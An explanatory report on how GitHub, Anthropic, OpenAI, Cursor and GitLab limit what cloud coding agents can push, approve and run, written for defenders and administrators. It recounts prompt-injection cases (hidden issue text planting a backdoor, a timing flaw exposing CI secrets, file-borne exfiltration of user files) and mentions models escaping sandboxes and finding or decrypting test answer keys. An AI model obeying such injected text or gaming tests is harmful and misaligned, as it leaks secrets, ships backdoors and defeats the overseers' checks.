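# Built-in repository permission limits on cloud coding agents

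## Branches, pull requests and cloud coding agents

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that works unattended on a coding task on a remote machine and proposes a change to a software project. GitHub Copilot cloud agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code on the web and Google Jules are examples. Their makers build in limits on who can start the agent, which part of the project it can write to, whether it can approve its own work, and whether its code can set off automated jobs before a person has looked at it. The best documented limits are those of Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), from the code-hosting company GitHub.

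In many organizations, agents already rank among the top contributors by volume of proposed changes, according to GitHub's guide to governing them. Some of these agents come from GitHub's competitors. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the automatic security checks already run on Copilot's code now also cover code from Claude and OpenAI Codex, which work directly in customers' projects on GitHub.

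The limits attach to a routine that programmers followed long before agents existed, and they make little sense without it.

### A bug fix from clone to release

Suppose an online shop's order form rejects any postcode with a space in it. The shop keeps its code on GitHub in a repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. A customer support worker reports the bug in an issue, an entry in the repository's list of problems and requests, and a developer takes it on.

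The developer clones the repository, which copies the files and their history to the developer's computer, and then creates a branch, a separate line of work. Every repository has a default branch, usually main, from which the team normally makes its releases. On the new branch, the developer corrects one line, adds a test that submits a postcode with a space, and commits both. The commit records this set of changes with an author, a date and a short message, and so far exists only on the developer's computer.

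The push uploads the commits to GitHub. To push, the developer needs write access, the repository role that lets a person push code and approve pull requests. The developer's software typically authenticates with an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository within stated permissions. Anyone who gets hold of the token can do whatever those permissions allow. The team can also use a ruleset, a set of rules that GitHub's servers enforce on chosen branches, to restrict what people with write access may do. The shop's ruleset blocks direct pushes to main, so the fix has to get there another way.

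A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a page for review and automated checks. The developer wants to see the test results before asking anyone for a review, so opens a draft pull request, which is marked as unfinished. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub does not automatically ask code owners to review it. A code owner is a person or team that the repository's CODEOWNERS file lists as responsible for certain files. In the shop, the payments team is the code owner of the order form.

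Opening the pull request starts the shop's CI workflows, which are automated jobs, such as test runs or deployments, that repository events start. On GitHub, these jobs run on a service called GitHub Actions. Some workflows need a secret (a stored password, key or token) to log in to a cloud provider or publish a package. A test workflow also runs the code on the branch, including whatever the author has just written, so code that no second person has read can run on a machine that may hold credentials.

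After the tests pass, the developer marks the pull request as ready for review, and GitHub notifies the payments team. A reviewer reads the changed lines, asks for one more test and then approves. The shop's rule on required approvals blocks merging until a set number of eligible reviewers have approved, in this case one. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

Then someone merges the branch, and its commits become part of main. In its guide to this routine, GitHub calls the branch a safe place to make changes, since nothing on it reaches the default branch before the merge. The last step, deployment, puts the new version on the servers that customers use. In many teams a merge to main starts deployment automatically, so the merge is the last decision a person makes. Before the merge, the team can discard a bad fix by deleting the branch. Afterwards the team can still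 revert the change, but customers may already have encountered it.

### The same fix with an agent doing the work

This time the developer assigns the issue to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the cloud agent responds only to people with write access. If the support colleague who wrote the issue has only read access, they cannot start the agent.

The agent gets its copy of the code on a temporary machine that exists only for that session. It can change only the repository in which the developer started the task. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can also read only that repository by default, but administrators can connect further sources through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data). Administrators can also tell Copilot to ignore certain files, but the overview states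 that the cloud agent does not follow this setting and can still see and edit those files.

The agent writes the fix, runs the tests and commits. Its commits list Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, and they link to the session's log. The agent can push to only one branch, which is either a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/" or, if someone called on it inside an existing pull request, that pull request's branch. It cannot push to main. The repository's own rules also apply, and a ruleset that the agent cannot satisfy, such as one that accepts commits only from certain authors, blocks it entirely.

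When a developer works with the agent on GitHub's website, it opens a pull request only on request, so that the developer can first read the changes on the branch and have the agent improve them. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit on Copilot, states as a principle that the agent prepares changes and the user decides whether they should become a pull request. This does not apply to tasks started from Slack, Teams or Jira, which lead straight to a pull request because those integrations offer no other option.

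Unlike the human developer's pull request, the agent's does not start the shop's CI workflows automatically. By default, GitHub requires workflow approval, which means a person with write access must approve before CI workflows run on an agent's pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns developers that if they asked Copilot for a pull request, their own approval of it will not count toward the required number. The developer in the shop is the requester, the person who gave the agent its task, and so still needs the payments team's approval. GitHub's documentation of April 2026 stated that Copilot could not mark its draft pull request ready for review, approve it or merge it.

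The product plays no part in deployment. By then the fix is an ordinary commit on main, and the shop's deployment workflow handles it like any other. GitHub keeps the repository's and the organization's Actions secrets, including the credentials for that workflow, out of the agent's session. It passes in only the secrets that someone has added specifically for Copilot.

These limits apply whether or not the postcode fix is any good. They take effect at the push, the CI run and the merge, where work on a branch starts to affect things outside it. Between those points the agent can write any code, and tests, scanners and reviewers still have to judge it.

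### Limits on the repository, the machine and single commands

The limits described so far all restrict repository actions, and this report is about limits of that kind. The same documentation, often on the same page, also describes two other kinds of limit, and people easily confuse the three.

Limits on the machine control what a running agent can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment that confines a program to certain files and resources, and a network firewall blocks connections to unauthorized addresses. Copilot cloud agent has a firewall by default, and GitHub destroys the agent's machine after each session, which can last at most 59 minutes. A firewall doesn't replace branch rules, which can keep a faulty postcode check off main but can't stop an agent from sending the shop's source code to a stranger's server.

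Machine limits can fail at their own job even when they work exactly as specified. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine that allows traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through the approved address to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this with a filter that lets requests to its service through only if they carry the session's own token.

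Permission prompts are a feature of tools that run on the developer's own computer, such as Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The developer approves or rejects file changes and potentially dangerous commands before the tool carries them out. This depends on the developer being present and reading the prompts. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The company then put the tool in a sandbox where most commands need no approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

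Developers also see fewer prompts if a model answers the easy ones. On October 26, GitHub (2026) made one such feature, assisted permissions, generally available in Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot desktop app and the code editor Visual Studio Code. When Copilot asks to run a command, use a file path or open a web address, a language model assesses the request. Requests that the model classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the developer decides on the rest. Enterprise administrators can switch the feature off, or keep it and forbid the looser "Allow All" mode, which approves every request without review. The announcement gives no figure for how often the model lets a harmful command through. Anthropic reports that its comparable auto mode in Claude Code catches roughly 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviors before they execute.

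Assisted permissions do not change any repository limits. Much of the confusion comes from the word "approve", which can refer to a command on a laptop, a CI run or a pull request. A model may now approve the command in place of a person, but by default GitHub still requires a person to approve the cloud agent's pull requests and the CI runs on them. Product names add to the confusion because "Copilot" and "Claude Code" each refer to both a local tool and a cloud agent. A developer can also use the /delegate command in Copilot CLI to hand a session over mid-task to Copilot on GitHub's servers, where nobody is at a terminal to answer prompts.

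### Four sources of harm

Why a limit is worth having depends on what might go wrong, and the same bad commit can have quite different origins.

The most mundane case is an honest mistake. For example, an agent asked to accept spaces in postcodes might remove the postcode check altogether, so that the shop starts posting parcels to addresses that do not exist. A careful reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that the check is gone.

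A prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. For example, an outsider might file a plausible bug report about postcodes and hide in it a request to add a small script that copies the shop's keys. Model makers have reduced this danger but not removed it, and a public repository lets strangers try as many times as they like. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against its model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when they have a hundred attempts and can adapt.

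A person may also use the agent to get around controls. A developer whose changes need a colleague's approval could have the agent write a change, then approve it as if it were somebody else's work. The agent is doing what it was told, so better model training would not help much.

Lastly, a model may pursue something other than the task. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to complete a task, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were facing so they could decrypt its answer key. In the last two cases, the models pursued the score instead of doing the exercise. It would be more serious if a model planted a weakness in the postcode fix and worded its pull request to keep the reviewer from noticing.

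Anthropic sorts the risks into user misuse, external attackers and model misbehavior. Model misbehavior includes both mistakes and misdirected effort, which are worth separating because they may change differently as models improve. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so misdirected effort may become a bigger problem.

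In practice, the origin of a harmful action can be hard to identify. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker's instructions came through the legitimate user, so a defense that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment hold in such a case, because they work regardless of the intention behind the request. Repository limits work the same way, since GitHub's servers can reject a push to main whatever the agent's reason for attempting it.

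### GitHub's threat model

*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (GitHub, 2025), a company blog post by Rahul Zhade, lists three classes of risk. It covers the agents that GitHub hosts, mainly the one now called Copilot cloud agent.

Data exfiltration happens when an agent with internet access leaks what it has read, by accident or because someone tricked it. GitHub's example of a severe case is a token with write access ending up on a malicious server. The firewall is meant to limit this risk, but GitHub automatically lets MCP traffic bypass it for usability. GitHub also withholds information the agent does not need, such as CI secrets, and revokes the agent's token when the session ends.

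The post's discussion of prompt injection focuses on hidden instructions. An issue may contain invisible characters that a model reads but a maintainer cannot see. GitHub tries to remove these characters before the text reaches the agent, and in public repositories the agent reads issue comments only from people with write access. This filtering does not remove visible instructions, so the maintainer must catch those by reading the issue before assigning it.

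GitHub's remaining class is unclear authority, which it calls "impersonation and proper action attribution". If one person files an issue and another assigns Copilot to it, it can be unclear whose instruction the agent is carrying out and with whose permissions. Under GitHub's rule, the agent acts for the person who started it, within that person's permissions, and the record shows both names.

One of the post's six rules covers honest mistakes, though they are not on its list of risks. Because "AI can and will make mistakes," GitHub bars its hosted agents from making irreversible changes without a human in the loop. Its examples are the ban on committing to the default branch and the hold on CI workflows. "Irreversible" is a slightly odd word for a commit to the default branch, which a team can revert in minutes. The word fits the consequences better, since a team cannot revert a leaked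 key or a customer's failed order.

The post gives less attention to the other two sources of harm, the model itself and the person who starts the agent. It mentions an agent "losing alignment", but the three classes do not include a model with aims of its own. It treats the person who starts the agent mainly as someone to protect, who must know what the agent has read and what it is about to do. It hardly considers that this person might cause the harm, although the rule that requesters' approvals do not count addresses that case.

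## Who may start the agent and whose authority it acts on

A developer can start Copilot cloud agent by assigning it an issue, by mentioning @copilot in a pull request comment, by giving it a security alert to fix, or from a code editor. Each method requires write access to the repository. If someone without that access comments "@copilot remove the postcode check" on one of the online shop's pull requests, the agent never receives the request. GitHub states in its April 2026 documentation that comments from people without write access are "never presented to the agent".

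Anyone with a GitHub account can usually comment on a public repository, but only the agent and a few people can push code to it. If the agent followed instructions from every commenter, strangers could use it to change code they have no permission to change themselves. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on their behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a user (or program) and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee with no right to see the payroll asks an agent with database access for everyone's salary. GitHub prevents the equivalent on a repository by letting only users with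 write access start the agent, since they could have pushed the same code to a branch themselves.

Withholding strangers' comments protects the agent even when the right person has started it. Suppose a developer asks Copilot to address the feedback on a pull request, and one comment is from a stranger. If the agent could read that comment, the model would have to determine whose instructions to follow, and models sometimes get this wrong. The drawback is that a stranger's good suggestion doesn't reach the agent unless somebody with write access repeats it.

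People with write access also make comments that they don't mean as instructions to the agent. Until August 2025, Copilot could treat an ordinary comment on its pull request as a request for changes. After users complained, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* update made it respond only when someone with write access mentions @copilot. Two developers can now discuss the postcode fix under the pull request without the agent rewriting it. The agent also stops responding to mentions once the pull request is merged or closed.

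### Filtering hidden text

Issues are harder to protect than comments. Anyone can open an issue on a typical public repository, and its text becomes the agent's task when a maintainer (here, someone with write access who looks after the project) assigns it to Copilot.

GitHub's filter removes invisible characters and HTML comments (notes in the source of a text that the web page doesn't display). It is meant to limit the agent to text the maintainer could have read.

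Most hidden messages to AI systems on GitHub are not attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) found 43 attacks, 345 defensive notes and 374 notes that projects used to direct their own agents. Of the attacks, 44% tried to steal the agent's secrets, 37% to divert it to an unrelated task, and 19% to forge its verdict on something it was assessing. Over half of the defensive notes told AI systems to leave alone a part of a form meant for humans. In the largest group of notes to projects' own agents, the agents coordinated with each other, for instance by claiming a task so that others would leave it alone. A filter that removes hidden text therefore also removes a good deal of harmless and useful text. The study may undercount attacks, because this kind of study can easily miss attackers who remove their traces.

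No such filter can catch instructions written in plain sight, because an issue is supposed to contain instructions. "Accept postcodes with a space" and "add a script that backs up the settings to this address" both look like ordinary requests, and only someone who knows what the shop wants can tell that the second is suspicious. If GitHub removed every request from an issue, the agent would have nothing to do. A second model could look for requests that seem out of place, but an attacker can word a malicious request to fit in.

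### When a maintainer assigns an outsider's issue

GitHub's rule is that the agent acts for whoever started it. Suppose an outsider reports the postcode bug and a maintainer assigns the report to Copilot. A simple argument for the rule is that the maintainer is entitled to direct the agent and, by assigning the issue, directs it to do what the outsider requested. On this argument, the agent acts on the maintainer's authority even though the outsider wrote the request.

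The maintainer may direct the agent, and GitHub can check this permission. But treating the text as the maintainer's instructions assumes that the maintainer could see all of it, that the agent received the same text, and that the maintainer wanted everything in it done. Security researchers have shown that the first two assumptions can be false.

In *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits tested whether an issue could contain instructions that the maintainer couldn't see. Its researchers built a small web application and filed an issue requesting Spanish and French versions. GitHub's filter removed HTML comments but let other hidden text through, so the issue looked like an ordinary translation request. Copilot produced a pull request that added the languages and a backdoor, which was in a file that programmers seldom review. Once someone merged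 and deployed the change, an attacker could run commands on the application's server. The test shows that the attack was possible against Copilot as of August 2025, but it gives no success rate. Because the researchers owned the repository, the test also can't show how many real maintainers would have assigned the issue to Copilot or merged the result.

Another test produced a similar failure in April 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, used hidden text in an issue to make Copilot search for secrets and get around its firewall. A person still had to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the attacks on Anthropic's and Google's tools, which ran inside CI workflows, needed no action from the victim. The hidden text was an HTML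 comment, which GitHub's documentation gives as its example of what the filter removes, and the article doesn't explain how the comment reached the agent.

GitHub paid the researchers $500 and classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. None of the three companies published a security advisory or requested an entry in the public catalog of known flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. GitHub runs Copilot cloud agent itself, so customers had no old version to replace. Still, maintainers would have had good reason to want to know about the problem when deciding whether to assign strangers' issues to the agent.

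A maintainer can also read an issue carefully and still approve text that differs from what the agent receives. In May 2025, days after the agent's launch, the security researcher Adnan Khan found a timing flaw, described in *Copilot or Coconspirator*. An issue's author could change the text after the maintainer had assigned the issue to Copilot but before Copilot read it, and then restore the original. Khan got the agent to commit a CI workflow that an outsider could start and that exposed the repository's secrets. GitHub blocked that way of starting the workflow two days after the report and fixed the timing flaw in July. In December 2025, Khan found that a second flaw, which he has not made public, was still present.

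*Split-Second Side Doors* recounts how the security company BoostSecurity independently found the same timing flaw and put the gap at about three seconds. The company generally advises tying every approval to the exact text or code that the person saw. The chip company NVIDIA had a similar problem with a program that copied outsiders' code into a repository for testing once a maintainer had approved it. The approval now has to name a specific commit, so it doesn't cover later changes. The equivalent for an issue is to check that nobody has edited the text since the assignment.

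Even with both flaws fixed, a maintainer could see all the text, assign exactly that text, and still not want everything in it done. A maintainer who assigns a long bug report usually wants the bug fixed, and may have skimmed past a request in the ninth paragraph. Khan reports that GitHub does not treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, and he agrees that the people who send prompts to agents have to check them. A good argument for this is that someone has to answer for the text, and the maintainer is the only person in the process who both knows the project and has a chance to read it. But making the maintainer responsible settles who is to blame after a backdoor gets in, and does much less to keep it out, particularly when a team assigns dozens of issues a day.

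The maintainer's authority, then, reasonably covers the parts of an outsider's text that the maintainer saw and understood as part of the job. GitHub can check who assigned the issue but not how much of the text the maintainer read or understood, and the agent has the same power to push either way. The formal definition of a confused deputy doesn't cover this case, since the maintainer has write access and both pairs are in R. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a wider account that does. In that account, the harmful request arrives inside a document or message that the agent reads. The service that carries out the action can check only that the credential is valid, so it can't detect that a stranger's text led the agent to use it.

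### Tracing the agent's work

Each commit lists the requester as Copilot's co-author, so the shop can trace a bad commit to the person who asked for it. Since March 2026, the commit message has also linked to the session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026), where a reviewer can look up why the agent made a change, even long afterwards. This matters most in a case like Khan's, where the issue may have been changed back to its harmless wording by the time anyone looks.

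Git lets people enter any author name on a commit, so names are easy to fake. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, and it stops matching if anyone alters the commit. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (April 2026) announced that the agent now signs all its commits, which GitHub marks as "Verified". Before that, the agent couldn't work in repositories that accept only signed commits. Microsoft's training unit *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* is out of date on this point and still lists unsigned commits as a limitation.

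"Verified" means that the commit came from Copilot and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't guarantee that the code is safe or that the requester wanted it. If someone successfully repeated the Trail of Bits attack today, the backdoor would arrive in a signed commit that lists the maintainer as co-author.

Since June 2026, the release notes that GitHub generates for a new version have credited a merged Copilot pull request to the developer who requested it, "with @copilot". Previously, they named only Copilot. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) presents this as recognition for the developer. The credit also gives users of the software a quick way to find someone to ask about a change.

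### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, a rival code-hosting company, runs its agents through a service account, which belongs to a program and which nobody can log in to. When a person starts an agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account and also carries the person's ID. According to *Composite Identity*, a GitLab page for developers, a request made with this token succeeds only if both the service account and the person have access to the resource.

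The agent always gets the more restrictive of the user's role and the service account's role. In GitLab, the service account is a Developer, which is a less powerful role than Maintainer, so when a Maintainer starts an agent, it has a Developer's permissions. This rule prevents the problem in the payroll example, because the agent can't open anything that the employee couldn't open alone.

GitHub gets a similar result more crudely, by admitting only people with write access and then giving the agent less than write access normally allows. The two systems differ more in how far an agent can reach. By default, Copilot can read and change only one repository. A GitLab agent can reach every project that its user can access and to which someone has added the service account. GitLab's *Composite identity*, the page for users, notes that this includes projects where the user has never run the agent.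 An instruction injected in one project could therefore do damage in another. Composite identity also doesn't protect against the outsider's issue, because the maintainer and the service account both have permission to take the harmful action.

GitLab records the two identities separately. When the agent pushes a commit with Git, the service account is listed as the author and the person as the committer, a second name that Git stores with each commit. The person is also the author of the merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), so they can't approve it under GitLab's default rule against approving one's own work. GitLab reasons that "prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself". This is a sensible rule about responsibility, but it is wrong as a description of the assigned issue case, where the maintainer wrote neither the backdoor nor the prompt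 for it.

### Automations

All of this assumes that somebody starts the agent, but since June 2026 Copilot can also start without being asked each time. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced automations, in which a user writes a prompt once and Copilot runs it every hour, day or week, or whenever someone opens an issue or opens or updates a pull request. The shop could have Copilot look for failing tests every night and try to fix them.

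GitHub treats the person who created an automation as the requester. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* states that anyone with write access can create one, and that GitHub attributes the resulting code and pull requests to the creator, who pays for the usage and can't approve the pull requests. This makes sense for a nightly test run, because the creator chose the task and wrote the instructions.

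It makes less sense when an event starts the agent. Suppose a developer creates an automation that tries to fix every newly reported bug. When a colleague opens an issue, Copilot acts on both the developer's prompt and the colleague's text. The developer counts as the requester, even if they are away at the time. By default, GitHub ignores events from people without write access, so the colleague must be someone who could have started the agent anyway. But the colleague's text still influenced the code, and GitHub's documentation mentions no rule against the colleague approving it.

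The default also depends on who triggered the event, and that person may not have written the text. If a developer pastes a customer's email into a new issue, the customer's text reaches the agent under the developer's name.

An automation's creator can choose to accept events from people without write access. The agent then works on text that no maintainer has read, which removes even the weak protection of a person glancing at an issue before assigning it. Two other limits reduce the risk. Automations work only in private and internal repositories, so the text would come from someone like the shop's support worker rather than anyone on the internet. The creator also picks the tools the automation can use. If it can only add labels to issues, a malicious issue can cause little more than a wrong label.

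Other people may not know that someone has made this choice, because an automation is visible only to its creator. GitHub confirms that even the repository's administrators can't see it. It is stored outside the repository's files, so nobody reviews it in a pull request. Colleagues can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt and logs, but only after the agent has run.

The secrecy can also cause confusion. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (August 2026) describes a feature that starts an automation when a comment contains text chosen by the automation's creator. A year earlier, GitHub had made Copilot respond only to comments that mentioned it by name, so that people could comment without starting it. With the new feature, a developer who doesn't know that an automation exists could start the agent by typing a phrase that a colleague chose.

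GitLab runs scheduled automations under a dedicated service account, with no human user. This makes its record more accurate than GitHub's, since nobody was there to make the request. But only the service account's role, and not a user's permissions, limits what the agent can do, and the merge request has no human author whom GitLab could stop from approving it.

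## Which branches the agent may push to

GitHub limits each Copilot session to one agent branch, either a new copilot/ branch or that of the pull request where someone mentioned @copilot.

### From a prefix to a single branch

When the agent launched in May 2025, GitHub's documentation instead stated that Copilot's access token allowed pushes only to branches beginning with copilot/. As worded, that rule separated the agent's work from everyone else's but let one session push to another session's branch. Suppose two developers at the online shop each had Copilot working on a task. If one of the agents read a malicious issue, it could have pushed to the other session's branch, which a colleague might already have reviewed. Limiting each session to one branch prevents this.

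The prefix also made it awkward to use Copilot on work that a person had begun, and GitHub dealt with this in stages. In July, GitHub's *Agents page* (2025) announced that users could pick a base branch, which the agent starts from and its pull request merges into. A developer halfway through redesigning the order form could have Copilot build on the unfinished redesign, but Copilot still pushed to a new branch of its own. In October, GitHub let people call the agent from an existing pull request. Copilot then opened a second pull request on top of the first, which stayed unchanged until someone merged the agent's changes into it.

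In March 2026, GitHub switched Copilot to pushing directly to the existing pull request's branch. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, people who want a separate pull request can ask for one in the comment, for example with "@copilot open a PR to fix the failing tests". A one-line test fix no longer needs its own pull request and merge, but Copilot can now write to branches that people created, all of which the launch rule had barred it from changing.

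Microsoft's training unit on the agent's security still describes the old rule, which let the agent push only to copilot/ branches. An administrator who relied on it might set up extra checks for branches with that prefix and miss whatever Copilot pushes elsewhere.

### Four places to enforce a branch limit

The prompt is the weakest place to set a branch limit. A company can tell the model to push only to copilot/fix-postcode, and the model will usually comply. But as Anthropic points out, measures aimed at the model shape what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do. If an injected instruction causes the model to push to main, the push goes through.

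A company can set a stronger limit by withholding the ordinary git push command, which accepts any branch name, and giving the agent a tool that uploads commits only to one fixed branch. But if the tool's credential is in a file on the agent's machine, the agent can write and run a program that reads the file and pushes to main without using the tool.

A company can keep the agent's GitHub access token off the machine where the agent runs, so that it can't be stolen from there. The agent then pushes through a proxy, a server that adds the token and relays the request to GitHub. The proxy can also refuse pushes to any branch the agent isn't allowed to change. A simpler alternative is to put a token on the machine that has few permissions and expires quickly, so that a thief gains little from it. The agent can still misuse that token for anything its permissions cover.

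The repository itself is the strongest place to enforce a branch limit. GitHub's servers check every push against the repository's rules, whichever program sent it, so the agent can't get around them by using another tool. However, rulesets work with branch names and accounts and don't distinguish between agent sessions. They can easily keep every agent off main, but they are poorly suited to confining one session to copilot/fix-postcode and another to copilot/fix-checkout. The tool or the proxy is better suited to that.

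GitHub limits Copilot's pushes by restricting both its tool and its credential. The agent can't run git push directly, and Microsoft's unit describes the credential as good for a "simple push only". GitHub has an advantage because it runs both the agent and the servers that receive the push. Other companies' agents reach GitHub through apps, whose permission to write code covers all of a repository's branches, so those companies have to build a branch limit themselves or leave it to the repository's rules.

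### Claude Code's GitHub proxy

Claude Code on the web used to have a one-branch limit similar to Copilot's, but Anthropic has since dropped it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the product, explained how the proxy worked. When Claude runs git push, Git on its virtual machine authenticates to the proxy with a credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the push, attaches the real GitHub token and sends the push on to GitHub. At that time, it also checked that the push was going to the branch configured for the session. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* also stated that pushes worked only to the session's current branch.

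The current version states the opposite, that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic refers customers who want such a limit to GitHub's branch protection rules and rulesets. The proxy still blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than branches, including tags. Tags label particular commits, usually with a version number, and many projects publish a new release whenever someone pushes one. An agent that could push tags might therefore release software without touching main.

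Convenience may explain the change. With Claude Code's auto-fix feature, for example, Claude watches an existing pull request and pushes a fix when a check fails or a reviewer comments. A user can turn this on by pasting the pull request's address into a session that may have been working on another branch.

The proxy no longer stops Claude from pushing to the default branch. In a repository without branch rules, a session could push the postcode fix straight to main if its user has permission. The shop's ruleset would normally block the push. But the proxy uses the user's GitHub token, so GitHub would presumably treat the push as the user's. If the ruleset exempts the lead developer, who sometimes has to make emergency repairs, the exemption would then also cover the lead developer's Claude sessions. Copilot acts under its own identity, and GitHub exempts it from a ruleset only if someone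 adds it to the list of exceptions.

An attacker who takes over a session can misuse the proxy while the session runs, but the proxy still prevents them from stealing the GitHub token and using it later. Anthropic promises this only for sessions on its own machines. An organization that runs Claude's sessions on its own infrastructure supplies the Git credentials, although it can choose to use Anthropic's proxy.

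### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex seems not to have let the agent push at all, at least in ordinary web tasks. According to OpenAI's *Admin Setup*, the cloud agent has no internet access by default while it works. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is creating new tasks in Codex the only way to update branches?*, a user asked Codex to fetch new commits and learned that its copy of the repository had no remote, the stored address that Git fetches from and pushes to. In another thread, *Codex Cloud not able to create automatic PRs*, a user complained about having to click a button for each pull request and had been unable to make Codex create one itself.

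Judging by two forum threads, the agent hands over its changes, a person decides whether to publish them, and OpenAI's service pushes them. A prompt injection during the task could then corrupt the changes but couldn't send them anywhere. Two threads are weak evidence for how a fast-changing product works now. Tasks started from Slack may also be an exception, since they come back with a link to a pull request, according to OpenAI's setup guide.

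OpenAI's service connects to GitHub through an app, the ChatGPT Codex Connector. A user in the forum thread *Agent unable to write to GitHub* quoted the app's permissions as "Read and write access to actions, code, issues, pull requests, and workflows". Write access to workflows lets an app change the files that define CI workflows. The same user's agent reported that it couldn't create a pull request because it had no write access, so an app's permissions don't always show what the agent can do.

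OpenAI's *Deploying Codex in Higher Education* (2026) states that Codex uses "short-lived, least-privilege" installation tokens and respects existing GitHub permissions and branch protection rules. Short-lived tokens are useful because a stolen one soon stops working. Respecting branch protection adds little, because GitHub's servers apply those rules to every app that pushes. A guide from California State University, Chico, updated in October 2026, repeats both assurances. Neither document names a branch that Codex can't push to.

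An installation token belongs to the app rather than to a person. According to GitHub, a request made with one depends only on the app's permissions, whereas a request made with a user access token also depends on the user's. If a support worker with read access to the shop's repository started a Codex task, and Codex pushed with an installation token, GitHub wouldn't check the support worker's permissions. OpenAI has to check them itself, and its setup guide says that users need access to the repository to push pull requests from their tasks. Mistral's cloud agent, Vibe Code Web, leaves this check to GitHub. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the agent clones and pushes with a user access token, so GitHub applies the narrower of the user's and the app's permissions.

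The coding company Cursor says in its 2025 documentation that its GitHub app needs repository access to clone code and "create working branches", but this doesn't limit the access to those branches. The app has broad permissions, while the token Cursor puts on each cloud agent's machine has narrower ones. Cursor's reply in the forum thread *Cloud Agent unable to edit PR description or add comment* describes this restriction as a deliberate security measure. The reply in *Cursor cloud agent access to github issues* calls it "a known gap", so customers can't easily tell whether it is meant to last.

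The limits on the agent's token don't protect branches. A user in *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write* reported that the token could push code but couldn't write to issues. If the token has the usual permission to write code, only the repository's rules can stop the agent from pushing to main.

Cursor's workaround for the missing permissions weakens the arrangement further. The reply in *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions* recommends creating a personal access token and adding it to the agent's environment, where GitHub's command-line tool will use it instead of the limited one. Cursor advises giving the token permission only for issues and pull requests in the repositories that need it. But the sample token in the reply starts with "ghp_", the prefix of GitHub's older personal tokens, which their owners can't restrict to chosen repositories. A developer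 who follows the example and creates an older token so that the agent can label issues could give the agent write access to every repository the developer can change.

### An accidental push to main

Agents on a developer's computer often work with the developer's full credentials. In Chico State's guide, for example, developers log in to GitHub's command-line tool with permission to read and write repositories and change workflow files. Programs on that computer can generally use the same login, and GitHub can't distinguish an agent's pushes from the developer's.

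The blog post *Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed* shows how easily a push can go wrong in such a setup. Its author runs Claude Code in containers (isolated environments on a computer) with permission prompts turned off. Each task gets its own worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository. For one worktree, a script created a branch called feature-x from main. Git then recorded main as the new branch's upstream, the branch on GitHub that it pushes to by default.

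The author, not the agent, then made a push that went to main, using a graphical Git program, GitKraken, which gave no warning. Git's command-line tool does warn when the names of the local and remote branches differ. The author changed the script to remove the upstream setting whenever the names don't match, so Git now won't push until someone names a destination.

An agent working in that folder could have made the same mistake while following its instructions. If the author had told it to work only on feature-x, it would have been on feature-x when the commits went to main. Reviewing the prompt wouldn't have revealed the error, which was in a configuration file. Copilot's push operation would have prevented the mistake, because GitHub chooses the destination regardless of the settings in the agent's copy of the repository. Claude Code's original proxy would have blocked the push too, but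 the current one would let it through. A ruleset on main would have stopped both the person and the agent.

### Harmful pushes to a permitted branch

A branch limit is based on the assumption that pushing code to a side branch has little effect. That is true for the shop's postcode fix, but it isn't true in every repository.

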